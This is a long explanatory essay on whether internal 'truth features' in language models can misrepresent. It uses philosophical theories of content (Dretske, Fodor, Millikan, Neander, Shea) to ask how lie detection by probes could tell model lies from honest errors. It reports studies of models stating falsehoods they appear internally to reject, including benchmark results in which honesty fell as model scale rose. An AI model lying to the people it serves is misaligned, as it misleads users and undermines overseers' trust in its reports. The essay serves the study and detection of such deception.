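# Misrepresentation in neural features and the difference between model error and model lying

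## A false statement and an internal signal that contradicts it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes write things that are false. Some of these falsehoods are mistakes, but others look more like lies, because the same model gives the right answer when nothing in the conversation favours the wrong one. Researchers often can't tell which is which from the text alone, so they look inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) describes a common strategy, which is to find an internal state that works like a belief and look for cases where the output disagrees with it. Whether a disagreement shows a lie depends on what the internal state means and whether it could ever be wrong.

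Suppose a user asks a model for a fun fact about the brain, and the model writes the well-known myth "Humans use only ten per cent of their brains." A researcher is monitoring a truth feature, a direction in the model's internal activity that has separated true statements from false ones on some test set, and it marks this sentence as false. The model may have lied, meaning that it took the claim to be false and wrote it anyway. It may have slipped, producing the myth through a route in the network that the truth feature doesn't influence, much as a person can repeat a saying without thinking about it. Or the researcher may have mislabelled the feature, and it actually responds to claims that people often dispute in print, as they do this one.

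Real models produce such disagreements. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that put a high probability on "yes" when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while a classifier reading its internal states favoured "no". On one set of factual assertions, the classifier was right 71.0% of the time for the model GPT-J, against 50.4% for GPT-J's own answers. Liu and colleagues found that in most mismatches either the output or the classifier was unsure, whereas earlier writers had taken such gaps as a sign of deception. Cases where the two confidently disagreed and the classifier was right were common on only one of three datasets, and the classifier also made many errors on that dataset. The models were small even then, and each experiment used a single prompt template, so the proportions may not carry over to current systems. *Do Hidden States Know More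 Than the Model Says?* (2026) answers its title question "Mostly Not", using a method that trains no classifier.

### How a feature gets a reading

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises that list layer by layer before it predicts the next token. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature is a direction or pattern in this space that researchers treat as one unit of meaning.

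One way to find a feature is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations. The researcher feeds the model statements of known truth value, records the activations at the last token of each, and fits a classifier to separate the two groups. All eight detectors that *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares are linear, meaning that they weigh the activations and add them up, and its basic truth probe follows this recipe. An even simpler method is to average the activations of each group and subtract one average from the other. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, do this with deceptive and honest role-play. If *d* is the resulting direction and *z* the activations for a new sentence, the score is a dot product:

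$$s(z) = \frac{d \cdot z}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

With *d* pointing from false to true, the reading is "true" when the score lies above a chosen threshold and "false" otherwise.

Suppose a toy network has three activations per token, which average (3, 1, −4) for true statements and (−3, 1, 4) for false ones. Subtracting gives *d* = (6, 0, −8), which has length 10, so the score weighs the three activations by 0.6, 0 and −0.8. The average true statement scores 5 and the average false one −5, which makes 0 a natural threshold. If the ten-per-cent sentence produces (2, 7, 4), its score is 1.2 + 0 − 3.2 = −2, and the reading is "false". The 7 is the largest activation, but it has no effect because its weight is 0. If a researcher moved the threshold to −3 to avoid false alarms, the same activations would give the reading "true". Al Zami and colleagues describe a real case, a probe on Llama-3.3-70B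 that ranks one set of lies well but flags none of them at a threshold chosen to flag only 1% of ordinary answers.

Researchers can also look for directions without labelling any statements first. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$z \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + \dots$$

where nearly all the strengths *f* are zero for any one token. Each direction in the dictionary is a dictionary feature. The reason for the detour is that single neurons rarely line up with single concepts; many researchers suspect that networks spread each concept across many neurons, as one of a crowd of nearly perpendicular directions. Anyone who uses the method has already assumed that concepts are linear and seldom active, as *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*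 (2025) points out. Somebody then has to look at the texts on which a dictionary feature is strong and think of a name for it.

Researchers choose a probe's label before fitting it and label an autoencoder's features afterward, but in both cases the label rests on a correlation they noticed or arranged, and it can be badly wrong. Al Zami and colleagues list earlier probes that had picked up on negation, the probability of the text, or its style. In one control experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes read activations over inserted replies that stated no answer, so lying could not vary from one reply to the next. The probes still separated cases where the model was instructed to deceive from those where it was instructed to be honest. Without this control, high accuracy at that task would look like lie detection.

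A model may also have more than one truth feature. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models contain truth directions of varying generality, some that work for any subject and others that work only in a single domain. Finding one of these directions therefore does not by itself establish what the model believes.

### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, which does the representing, from the content, which is what it represents. On a map, the lines are vehicles and the streets are content. Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both, and the essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two of the field's best-known papers. In a 2020 paper on circuits by Olah and colleagues, features are things inside the network with weights connecting them, but a few lines away a feature is something in a picture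 that the network might detect. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly use the word for properties of the input, such as the colour red, but also for directions in activation space.

The vehicle sense is safer for lie detection, because researchers can measure a direction, but its meaning is in dispute. In the toy example, the vehicle is the direction with weights 0.6, 0 and −0.8, which takes the value −2 on the ten-per-cent sentence. The content might be that the sentence is false, that people often dispute it, or that a correction tends to follow sentences like it. Measuring the −2 more exactly would not help anyone choose between these.

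A label can cause confusion about what a direction represents. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) uses the word "lying" for a direction found by contrasting true with false statements. That contrast does not distinguish lying from being mistaken. The paper acknowledges this and states that it takes no view on intent, but a reader who sees only the label could easily miss the distinction.

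### Why a representation must be able to fail

A state misrepresents when its content doesn't fit the case at hand, as when many people glance at an electrical outlet and see a face. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) discusses this example and another in which a person wears prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. At first, the wearer reaches left for things on the right. The natural explanation is that the wearer's visual system misrepresents where things are. But information alone can't justify calling this an error, because the flipped image carries exactly as much information as the normal one.

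Many philosophers hold that a state that cannot be wrong represents nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains why with a belief about the weather. A state is the belief that today is sunny only if it is true on sunny days and false on other days. A state that counted as correct whatever the weather would set no condition for the day to meet, so it would not be about anything.

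Many signals carry information but cannot be false. If Colleen's spots mean measles in the way that smoke means fire, then she has measles. If she doesn't, the spots never meant measles. The sentence "Colleen has measles" means the same thing whether or not she has the disease, so it can be false. This contrast comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, and *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) likewise treats information as always true and representation as fallible. A truth feature could be a representation or only carry information. If it means whatever activates it, it can't misrepresent anything, because the cause of each apparent mistake becomes part of its content.

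Harding proposed in 2023 that a neural network's activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the network uses that information in its task, and the activations could misrepresent the property. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) illustrates the last condition with a network that judges whether two items are the same. If a pair of different items puts the network into the state it normally enters for matching pairs, and the network then gives the wrong label, it is natural to say that the state misrepresented the pair and that this helps explain the error.

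*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* sums up the point as "to be able to represent, you must be able to misrepresent" and turns it into an experiment. For the truth feature, a researcher would copy its value from a true sentence into the model's processing of the ten-per-cent sentence, then check whether the model continues as though the myth were true. A positive result would show that an outside intervention can make the state wrong, but not whether the state is ever wrong without one.

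Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, drops the requirement that representations be able to misrepresent, for two reasons. First, misrepresentation and failure don't always coincide, since a map of Toronto that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else still serves a driver who keeps to the highways. Second, knowledge represents the world, although nobody can know a falsehood. The map seems a poor example, since it can only be wrong about the side streets if maps can be wrong. And a person who knows that it is raining has a belief that would have been false on a dry day, though no one would then have called it knowledge. Even if Yetman is right about representation in general, lie detection needs a stand-in for belief in particular, and beliefs can be false.

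### Lies and honest errors

The usual working definition of a lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false, though philosophers argue over whether to add an intention to deceive, among other things. An honest error is a false statement that the speaker believes is true.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes and that the model intends the hearer to accept. They call a model inaccurate when its belief differs from the truth. To find the belief, they ask the model about the same fact three times without any pressure, and add two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no. If the answers clash, they record no belief and therefore no lie. To get the statement, they ask again in a situation that gives the model a reason to say something false. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing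 power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60).

Under this procedure, if a model states the brain myth as a fun fact but calls it a myth whenever someone asks neutrally, its default belief contradicts the fun fact, which is therefore a candidate for a lie. If the model repeats the myth every time, it has made an honest error. The procedure infers belief from what the model writes on other occasions, without looking inside the network. A truth feature might show what the model believed when it stated the fun fact.

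A wrong answer alone is weak evidence of lying, so evidence of that kind is also needed. The grading rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) treat an answer as ordinary error if the model is mistaken, misreads an option or miscalculates, unless separate evidence points to an attempt to mislead. A truth feature that reads "false" might contribute to that evidence, provided the feature has been interpreted correctly.

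Both definitions assume an internal state that can be false. Honest error depends on this directly, because a speaker who asserts a falsehood and represents it as true has a false internal state. A speaker who could never believe a falsehood could state one only by lying or by talking without any view of the matter.

Lies depend less directly on fallible belief, because a liar's belief is usually correct. If the model lied about the brain, for example, its belief about the brain was correct. But if its truth feature gave a reading on every statement and could never be wrong, every false assertion would come with a contradicting signal and count as a lie. A lie detector would then flag the same statements as a fact-checker. Lies that happen to be true would also be impossible, because they require a false belief. For example, someone who believes the myth and writes "humans use virtually all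 of their brains" to mislead has lied, even though the statement is true.

So the reading of −2 can count as the model's own view of the ten-per-cent claim only if the same feature could mistakenly read "false" on some sentence. Test results alone don't establish this, because when a truth feature reads "false" on a true statement, one researcher can call the reading a mistake and another can take it as evidence that the feature never meant "false".

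## Why a pure indicator can never be wrong

If a feature reads "false" on a true statement, we need some view of what its readings mean before we can call that a mistake. One straightforward view is indicator semantics, which holds that a state represents whatever it reliably carries information about. This view suits interpretability research because researchers can measure what a feature correlates with. But if correlation alone determines what a state means, the state can never be wrong. Philosophers have spent more than forty years trying to fix this problem.

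### Dretske's definition

The American philosopher Fred Dretske worked out a strict version of the idea in a 1981 book, *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives the central definition in one line. A signal carries the information that something is the case only if, given the signal, the probability that it is the case is 1. For a state *N* and a condition *F*:

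$$P(F \mid N) = 1$$

Without the signal, the probability of the condition must be below 1, because a signal carries no information about something already certain. The connection between them must also be lawful. A thermometer in one room carries no information about the room next door, even if both happen to be at 72°F, because it would have read 72 whatever the temperature next door.

If *N* occurs and carries the information that *F*, then *N* could not have occurred without *F*, so *F* is the case and the content is true. If *N* ever occurs without *F* in otherwise ordinary conditions, then the probability of *F* given *N* was always below 1, and *N* never carried the information that *F* in those conditions, even when *F* was the case. The exception is therefore not an error, because *N* did not have the content that *F*.

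Dretske accepts that information can't be false, and says that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. The same conclusion is much less acceptable for beliefs. *Covariance II*, a critical study of theories like his, points out that if a state's meaning is part of the information it carries, it looks as if "there can't be a false representation."

Dretske argues that a fuel gauge can meet the standard of a probability of 1 even though its spring could always break. Whenever we talk about information, he says, we hold some background conditions fixed, such as the state of the spring and the wiring. These are the channel conditions, and their possible failures don't count toward the probability. The gauge can therefore carry information, but it still can't be wrong, because if the spring breaks, the reading no longer carries any information about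 the fuel, true or false.

### The horse and the cow at night

Someone looks out of a window at night and mistakes a cow for a horse. The cow has activated a brain state that horses usually cause. On the indicator view, this state means "horse or cow at night", because it occurs with both, so it is correct about the cow, even though we would naturally say that it means "horse" and is wrong this time. Jerry Fodor, another American philosopher, made this famous in 1984 as the disjunction problem, in which each apparent mistake counts as correct because its cause is added to the state's meaning with another "or".

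*Covariance II* argues that cows count even if they rarely cause the state, because a sufficiently detailed description makes the connection reliable. This cow, at this distance and in this light, would cause the state every time. Some mistakes are regular even without that detail, as when a person who can't tell shrews from mice takes every shrew for a mouse.

Boghossian observes in *Naturalizing Content* that the problem arises even when no one makes a mistake. One thought often causes another, so a person thinking about horses may start thinking about cows when no cow is present. If every cause of a state is part of its content, the state that means "cow" must also mean "thought about horses". The same would hold for a language model whose horse feature became active on the word "saddle".

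In the dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, Wentworth and Petersen (2025) apply the problem to interpretability. They imagine a network that removes noise from pictures and has an activation vector for horses. When it is given a noisy picture of a cow at night, the horse vector becomes active and the network cleans up the picture as though it showed a horse. A researcher looking for a vector that is active if and only if horses are involved would pass over this one, or might find it and call it polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several different things. Wentworth and Petersen argue that current methods are mostly correlative, and that correlations can't distinguish a vector with two meanings from a vector with one meaning that is sometimes wrong.

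The researcher may also have found a slightly wrong direction, in which case the network's own horse state was never active on the cow. Better measurement could fix that, but it could not decide between the other two descriptions, because both predict exactly the same activations. "Horse" is so tempting in this example because of the picture that comes out, which is evidence about how the network uses the vector.

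Petersen is less sure how the problem applies to language models. If a model writes that the earth is flat, a reader can call the sentence false, but the model may be predicting the next words of its text very well, and so making no error at that task. The standard for calling the output an error then seems to come from the reader, much as an encyclopedia article is wrong only for people who take it to be about the world.

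### A thousand statements

A hypothetical test shows how the disjunction problem would arise for a truth feature. A researcher runs 1,000 statements through a model and counts how often the feature is active, interpreting activation as "true".

| Kind of statement | Number | Feature active |
|---|---|---|
| True | 500 | 475 |
| Plain falsehoods | 400 | 8 |
| Popular misconceptions | 100 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 543 |

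The feature looks good because it is active on 95% of the true statements and only 2% of the plain falsehoods. The researcher would probably attribute the 60 misconceptions to the model learning from people who believe them. On that interpretation, the feature means "true" and is wrong 68 times.

But "true" fits only 475 of the 543 activations (87%), while "true or widely repeated" fits 535 (99%). If correlation determines content, the second description is better, and 60 of the 68 errors become correct readings. If the remaining 8 all happen to contain an exact date, "true, widely repeated or exactly dated" fits every activation, and the feature has made no errors by this test.

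The longer description, "true or widely repeated", fits the feature better than "true" even when we count misses, which Dretske's definition leaves out. The correlation coefficient between the feature's activity and the property, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none, is 0.86 for "true or widely repeated" and 0.82 for "true". The longer description does worse on misses alone, because the feature is active on 95% of the true statements but misses 40 of the misconceptions, which lowers the figure to 89% for statements that are true or widely repeated.

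Dretske's demand for a lawful connection rules out some trivial descriptions. A list of the 543 statements would fit perfectly, but being on the list doesn't cause anything. "Widely repeated" is harder to rule out, because how often a claim appears in the training text could plausibly affect a language model's activations.

The same treatment works for readings of "false". The feature is inactive on 457 statements, 432 of them false and 25 true. If most people find all 25 true statements surprising, then "false or surprising" describes every statement on which the feature is inactive. Under that description, a monitor that flagged a model for stating one of these 25 facts would be correct, even though the model had told the truth.

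The fit of "true" also depends on what the researcher put into the test, even when the network stays the same. Without the misconceptions, "true" would fit 475 of 483 activations, or 98%, and the longer description would do no better. With 300 misconceptions instead of 100, and the same rate of activation, it would fit 72%.

### A lower threshold

The obvious fix is to require less than certainty. If 85% is enough, the feature can mean "true" at 87%, and the other 68 activations count as errors again.

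Dretske considered lower thresholds and rejected all of them. Suppose the threshold is 90%. A signal could make each of two conditions 91% probable and so carry the information that each holds. But if the conditions are independent, the probability that both hold is only 83%, so the signal wouldn't carry the information that both hold. A similar loss occurs when one signal passes information to another. Dretske thinks a copy of a copy should still carry the original information, but two links that are each 91% reliable can together fall below the threshold. If losses simply multiply, ten such links preserve only 39%, which would make it hard to trace information through the many layers of a network. Finally, any cut-off seems arbitrary. Someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red, and it would be odd to say that they have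 the information that it is.

A lower threshold also doesn't determine which content a feature has, though an interpretability researcher might accept the imperfect signal, as engineers often do. Every true statement is also "true or widely repeated", so the longer description fits at least as many activations as "true" does and passes any threshold that "true" passes.

To exclude the longer description, the researcher could pick the most specific content that passes. Dretske's 1981 theory uses a rule of this kind to choose among the many pieces of information a signal carries. The rule causes no problems with a threshold of 1, but at 85% it can pick content that is too specific. Only 462 of the 543 activations need to fit, so if 465 of them are on true statements of under twenty words, "true and under twenty words" passes and is more specific than "true". The feature would then be wrong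 whenever it was active on a longer true statement, although nobody would call those readings errors.

### A learning period

Even in 1981, Dretske made room for error by separating beliefs from the information they develop to carry. His model was a map. Blue ink on a map means water because mapmakers use it to carry that information, and it still means water where a careless mapmaker has put it on dry land. Learning gives brain states a similar role. An adult shows a child birds and other things, and corrects the child's mistakes, until some state in the child's head responds to the information that something is a bird. If the child later sees an airplane and says "bird", the same state is active without that information, and the child has a false belief. Dretske's strict condition applied to information, and learning was supposed to explain how beliefs could be false.

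The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two of Fodor's objections. The first is that children use a word both rightly and wrongly for a long time, and no particular day marks the end of learning, after which uses no longer fix the word's meaning and can be mistaken. The second objection would hold even if there were such a day. Suppose a child has learned "dog" without ever meeting a fox, and mistakes a fox for a dog the day after lessons end. If the child had met the fox a day earlier, the fox would have activated the same state. So there is as much reason to say that the child learned "dog or fox" as "dog". The teacher meant to teach "dog", but a theory that relies on the teacher's intentions explains the content of one mind by assuming the content of another.

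The first objection is weaker for neural networks than for children, because a network's training often stops at a definite step and the weights then stay fixed. The second objection applies in full. Suppose the researcher in the example had trained the probe on only the 500 true statements and 400 plain falsehoods. A misconception would have activated the probe as readily as it does now. "True" and "true or widely repeated" would have fitted the training set equally well, and only the researcher's intention would have favoured "true".

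Dretske had a sensible test for choosing between contents that go together during learning. All water contains oxygen, so a child who learns to recognise water also gets examples of things that contain oxygen. To find out which the child has learned, we can present rust or air, which contain oxygen but aren't water. The child doesn't respond to them, so the child hasn't learned the concept of oxygen. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they try a probe on new kinds of statements. Here, though, the test counts against the content "true", because the feature responds to 60 of the 100 misconceptions, which are widely repeated but not true.

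Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (*Ergo*, 2022) turns these difficulties into a dilemma about whether the correlation must be perfect while the content is forming. Suppose first that it must. Then the content is definite, and errors can occur only later, when the learner leaves the environment in which the correlation held. But hardly any learning meets this standard. Animals make mistakes throughout their training, their surroundings are noisy, and people keep getting better at recognising things for decades. Few states would therefore ever acquire a content.

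Suppose instead that an imperfect correlation is enough for a state to represent something. Errors are then possible from the start, but the state correlates imperfectly with many things. In Buckner's example, a state that controls how a bird catches its food correlated during learning with houseflies, flies in general, prey, and small, dark, moving specks. Each of these also correlated to some degree with getting fed, so reinforcement alone doesn't single one out. If the bird snaps at a drifting speck of soot, it has made a mistake if the state represents houseflies, flies or prey, but not if it represents small, dark, moving specks.

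The same choice applies to the truth feature. Its correlation with truth was never perfect, so on the strict reading it doesn't mean "true". On the loose reading it might, but it might equally mean "widely repeated" or "the sort of thing found in reference works". The 60 activations on misconceptions are errors only under some of these meanings.

### Ideal conditions

Philosophers have also tried to define a state's content by what would cause it in good conditions. In normal weather a tree adds one ring each year, so twelve rings on a stump mean twelve years of growth, even though a year of terrible weather may leave no ring. Similarly, a state might mean "horse" because only horses would cause it in daylight, at close range and with nothing in the way. If a cow causes the state at night, the state is then wrong, because its content depends only on what would cause it in good conditions.

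For a truth feature, the equivalent of daylight might be a clearly worded statement about a well-documented subject, but many misconceptions also fit that description. To exclude them, the researcher would have to add that the model has no false beliefs about the subject. This assumes that some of the model's states are beliefs and can be false, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. *Covariance II* raises the general objection that a system recognises things reliably only if it has the right background knowledge, so nobody can describe the ideal conditions without mentioning what the system already represents.

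The choice of conditions can also decide the result in advance. A researcher who believes the feature means "true" will exclude the misconceptions as interference. One who thinks it means "widely repeated" will exclude obscure truths that activate the feature only because they resemble familiar ones. Each has chosen conditions that fit their own interpretation, and the activations provide no basis for preferring one set of conditions to the other.

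Boghossian argues that no conditions could guarantee that a state had only the right cause, because what people come to believe depends on what else they believe. Even in perfect light, someone in Australia with excellent eyesight can mistake a currawong for a magpie, a similar black and white bird, if they falsely believe that Australia has no currawongs. With suitable background beliefs, nearly anything can lead to nearly any thought, so ideal conditions would have to exclude an endless list of other beliefs. Language models are at least as vulnerable to this problem, because a user can supply a false premise in the prompt.

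### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor had once favoured ideal conditions himself, but later tried a more ingenious approach, based on how one causal connection depends on another. Horses cause the "horse" state, and so do cows at night, but cows cause it only because they look like horses and horses cause it. If horses stopped causing the state, cows would stop too. But if a person learned to tell cows from horses in the dark, cows would stop causing the state and horses would still cause it.

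On this theory, a state means "horse" if it is a law that horses cause it, and all its other causes depend on that law but the law doesn't depend on them. This dependence must hold now, however the connections formed. If past dependence were enough, the theory would wrongly treat salivation in Pavlov's dogs as a thought about food, since the dogs came to salivate at a bell only because they already salivated at food.

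Unlike a simple correlation, this theory doesn't automatically favour the longer description. It also raises a sensible question about the truth feature. Do misconceptions activate it because they resemble truths, or do truths activate it because people often repeat them? If misconceptions activate it by resembling truths, the feature means "true", and training the model to recognise misconceptions should leave its response to truths intact. If truths activate it because people repeat them, the feature means something like "familiar", and a true statement that nobody had ever repeated would not activate it.

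It is hard to say what would happen if one of the connections broke. *Covariance II* uses the example of mice and shrews. Shrews cause the "mouse" state because they look like mice. Their connection to the state could break because shrews stopped looking mousey, which would leave mice unaffected, or because a mousey look stopped causing the state, which would cut off mice as well. The connection between mice and the state could break in the same two ways. To get the asymmetry, Fodor has to suppose the first kind of break for shrews and the second for mice, and the theory gives no independent reason for treating them differently. *Covariance II* concedes that this isn't a decisive refutation, but calls it hard to believe that a state means "mouse" because of such carefully chosen suppositions.

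Another objection is that an electrode or a hallucinogen could activate the "horse" state even if horses had no effect on it. If such causes count, almost no state meets Fodor's conditions. The objection applies especially to neural networks, because interpretability researchers routinely activate features by adding a direction to a network's activations. A truth feature would respond to this even if true statements had never activated it. Fodor could exclude causes that bypass the network's input, but then his theory would need a separate principle for deciding which causes count, which the theory itself was meant to provide.

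Boghossian goes further and argues that asymmetric dependence amounts to a version of the appeal to ideal conditions. For horses to be the fundamental cause of the state, there must be some possible situation in which only horses cause it. The closest such situation then serves as the ideal conditions, so the same problems arise.

### Errors that never vary

All these repairs work best when mistakes are rare and irregular. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that theories like Dretske's and Fodor's have trouble with mistakes that everyone makes in the same way all the time. If nothing is really coloured, for example, every experience of red is wrong in the same way, and the experience has no correct cases to correlate with.

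Popular misconceptions could produce a milder version of this in a language model. Suppose the truth feature were active on all 100 misconceptions, however the researcher phrased them. "True" would then fit only 475 of 583 activations, or 81%, while "true or widely repeated" would still fit 99%. The case for calling this a mistake would weaken as the model made it more consistently. Yet the standard example of honest error is a model that repeats the brain myth in every conversation with no incentive to do so. If its truth feature is also active on the myth every time, a theory based on correlation will make errors hardest to identify in the cases where they are most obviously honest.

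### What Dretske changed

Few philosophers now defend the pure view. Dretske moved further from it in a 1986 paper on misrepresentation, where he argued that what a state means depends on what it has the function of indicating. If someone fills a car's tank with water, the fuel gauge still has the function of indicating fuel, so it is wrong when the needle points to "full".

Explaining misrepresentation as a failure of function requires some way of telling what a state's function is. Dretske's test case was a marine bacterium with internal magnets that align it with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field lines slope downward, and by following them the bacterium swims away from the oxygen-rich surface water, which would kill it. A bacterium from the southern hemisphere has reversed magnets, so if someone moves it to the North Atlantic, it swims up and dies. Its magnets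 misrepresented the direction of oxygen-free water if their function is to indicate that direction, but they worked correctly if their function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field.

Dretske suspected that such a simple organism gives no grounds for preferring the first answer, so he looked to more complicated organisms. Suppose an organism has a temperature sensor as well as magnets, and either can activate the same internal state, which makes the organism turn around. That state corresponds to the direction of safe water, but not to the magnetic field alone or to temperature alone. If the organism can also learn new cues, we can't say the state means a fixed list of cues instead, because there is no such list.

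*Covariance II* grants that this is progress but doubts that functions contribute anything to it. Dretske rules out the magnetic field because the state would not correlate with it even in ideal conditions. This argument is about correlation in ideal conditions, so the mouse and the shrew are as hard to separate as before.

In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske gave functions a firmer basis. On his account, a brain state gets its function when learning puts it in control of some behaviour because of what it indicates, and it keeps that function even if it later becomes unreliable. Buckner aims the dilemma at this version. *Indication and adaptation* (1992) also concludes that Dretske's combination of correlation and function fails, but finds some pointers to a better theory in the failure. Other philosophers have developed accounts that rely much more heavily on function and use,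 but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is still no general agreement on how to separate the causes that fix content from the rest.

### How researchers label features

Interpretability researchers rarely state a theory of content, but some of their methods follow the pure view. Baker and colleagues sort scientists' uses of the word "representation" into three levels. At the least demanding level, which they call "Representations as Information", a state represents anything with which it has a genuine statistical connection, whether or not the system uses it. They find this usage fairly common in machine learning and defend it for some purposes, since researchers can compare the mathematical properties of two networks without first settling what a representation is.

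The prism glasses are an example of an error that this level can't explain. This level also allows one state to have many contents at once. For example, one kind of cell in the visual cortex responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. The cell could represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects or a bit of texture, and at this level it represents all of them.

Naming a dictionary feature after the texts that activate it most strongly works at this level. If the truth feature from the invented test were a dictionary feature, its twenty strongest activations might all be on statements like "Paris is the capital of France." These statements are true, but also familiar, short and easy to find in a reference book. The researcher will probably name the feature "true" because that is the most interesting of these properties, but the twenty examples can't show whether the name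 is right.

Checking the label on weaker activations helps to reveal the misconceptions, but the researcher still has to decide what to do about them. Researchers often test a label by how well it predicts where the feature will be active. On the 1,000 statements, "true" predicts correctly for 907 and "true or widely repeated" for 927, so a researcher who wants the most accurate label will choose the second. Under that label, the feature is no longer wrong about the 60 misconceptions that activate it, and its readings can't show that the model mistook any of them for the truth.

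## How use gives a feature something to be wrong about

Correlation can't separate "true" from "true or widely repeated", so use-based theories of content also draw on what later parts of the system do when a state is active, and usually on how the system came to work that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Ruth Millikan and David Papineau were the first to build a theory of this kind around the users of a state, each in 1984.

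### The frog and the pellet

The usual test case is a frog, which shoots out its tongue at anything small and dark that moves past its eyes. In a pond, many of those things are insects, so the frog gets fed. Suppose an experimenter rolls a black pellet past and the frog snaps at it. On the indicator view, the brain state that triggers the tongue means "insect or pellet", so the frog has made no mistake.

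Millikan starts from the part of the frog that uses the state, which she calls its consumer. Here that is the prey-catching system. Frogs have this system today because its snaps sometimes brought in food, and well-fed frogs left more offspring. A snap could help in this way only if there was food where the frog snapped, so on Millikan's account the state means that there is food there. When a pellet triggers the state, there is no food there, so the state is wrong.

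Pellets don't become part of the state's content just by activating it, because snapping at pellets never helped a frog survive. The state's connection with food, however, can be weak. Suppose that only 30 of every 100 snaps in the history of frogs caught food. By Dretske's standard, the state never carried the information that food was present, because the probability was 0.3 and not 1. For Millikan, it can still mean food, because the snaps that caught food explain why frogs have the system at all.

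Critics object that this kind of condition contains too much. A frog may die if it eats an infected fly, or if it snaps at a healthy one while a crow is nearby, so the frog's state might have to mean "uninfected food with no crow about". It might have to include oxygen and gravity too, since snapping wouldn't have helped without them. Millikan replies that content covers only circumstances that vary with the state. This excludes gravity but not infections or crows, which come and go. A better answer to those cases is that her theory uses the least detailed explanation of past success, a point Shea (2018) brings out in *Representation in Cognitive Science*. We can explain why frogs survived by saying that snapping brought in food, without mentioning crows.

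Karen Neander, another philosopher, starts from the part of the frog that produces the state, the visual system. It can't detect nutrition, and it reacts the same way to a fly and to a pellet of the same size and speed. Natural selection favoured a response to small, dark, moving things, so that is what the state means. It can't have favoured a sensitivity to food, because no frog's eyes ever had one. The response spread because such things were often edible, but on Neander's account that isn't part of what the state means.

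If Neander's theory is correct, the frog therefore represents the pellet accurately. The theory still allows for misrepresentation. Frogs with certain kinds of brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand, or even their own limbs, and a state that means "small, dark and moving" misrepresents a hand.

The history of selection doesn't settle this dispute, because detecting small, dark, moving things and swallowing food both helped the frog survive, the first by leading to the second. Neander appeals to the science of vision, which explains how a brain works out visible features before hidden ones. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that none of the many proposed solutions is convincing. But both theories exclude some of the state's causes from its content, which correlation alone couldn't do.

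A truth feature could give rise to the same dispute. The early layers of a language model respond to text, and they cannot examine a brain to check how much of it people use. If content depends on what the producer can respond to, the feature may mean something like "the kind of claim that reliable texts make". If content depends on what later layers need, the feature could mean "true", provided that truth was what helped those layers succeed in training.

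### A task in place of a consumer

A consumer is easy to find in the frog, at least in outline. Shea doubts that brains in general contain such clearly separate consumers, because signals run forward, backward and sideways between areas, and behaviour depends on many states at once. Language models are similar in that many later parts of the network use the same activations, and none of them is a separate device that turns the truth feature into behaviour. Treating each layer as the consumer of the layer before it raises another problem. The layer's output is another internal state, and it is hard to say when that output is a success without already knowing what it should represent.

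Shea's own account doesn't need a consumer. It starts from what Shea calls task functions, which are outcomes a system produces robustly, from many starting points and despite interference. The system must also produce them because of natural selection, learning from feedback or the outcomes' past contribution to keeping it going. Getting food is presumably a task function for the frog, if the frog can catch insects at various distances and angles and has stayed alive by eating them. Snapping at a pellet then fails at the task, which seems to put Shea closer to Millikan than to Neander on this case.

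Shea illustrates how content explains failure with a simple machine that moves along a line. Suppose there is a power source at 10 metres. One register tracks the machine's position, and another part subtracts the register's value from a fixed target of 10 and drives the wheels until the difference is zero. From 4 metres the difference is 6, so the machine moves forward and stops at the power source. If noise adds 2 to the register, it reads 10 when the machine is at 8 metres. The difference is then zero, so the machine stops 2 metres short with its battery running down. The register misrepresents the position, which explains why the machine fails to recharge.

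The explanation depends on the machine's history. Suppose an earthquake in a workshop assembled an identical machine, and a random event then changed its target from 10 to 7. Nothing would make 7 a mistake rather than a new destination. But once the machine has recharged at 10 metres a few times, it is still running because it reached that spot, and stopping at 7 counts as a failure. For the same reason, use can't just mean what the system is currently disposed to do with a state. If that determined the state's function, a fault would only give the state a different function.

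### Harding's tests for a network

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns what these theories have in common into tests for language models. Harding divides a system into an encoder, which turns an input into a list of activations, and a decoder, which turns the activations into an output. In the frog, the encoder would be the eyes and visual pathways, the activation would be the state that triggers the tongue, and the decoder would be the prey-catching system. In a language model, the researcher chooses a layer and treats everything before it as the encoder and everything after it as the decoder. The tests also need a task, which is a finite set of inputs and a score by which some outputs are better than others.

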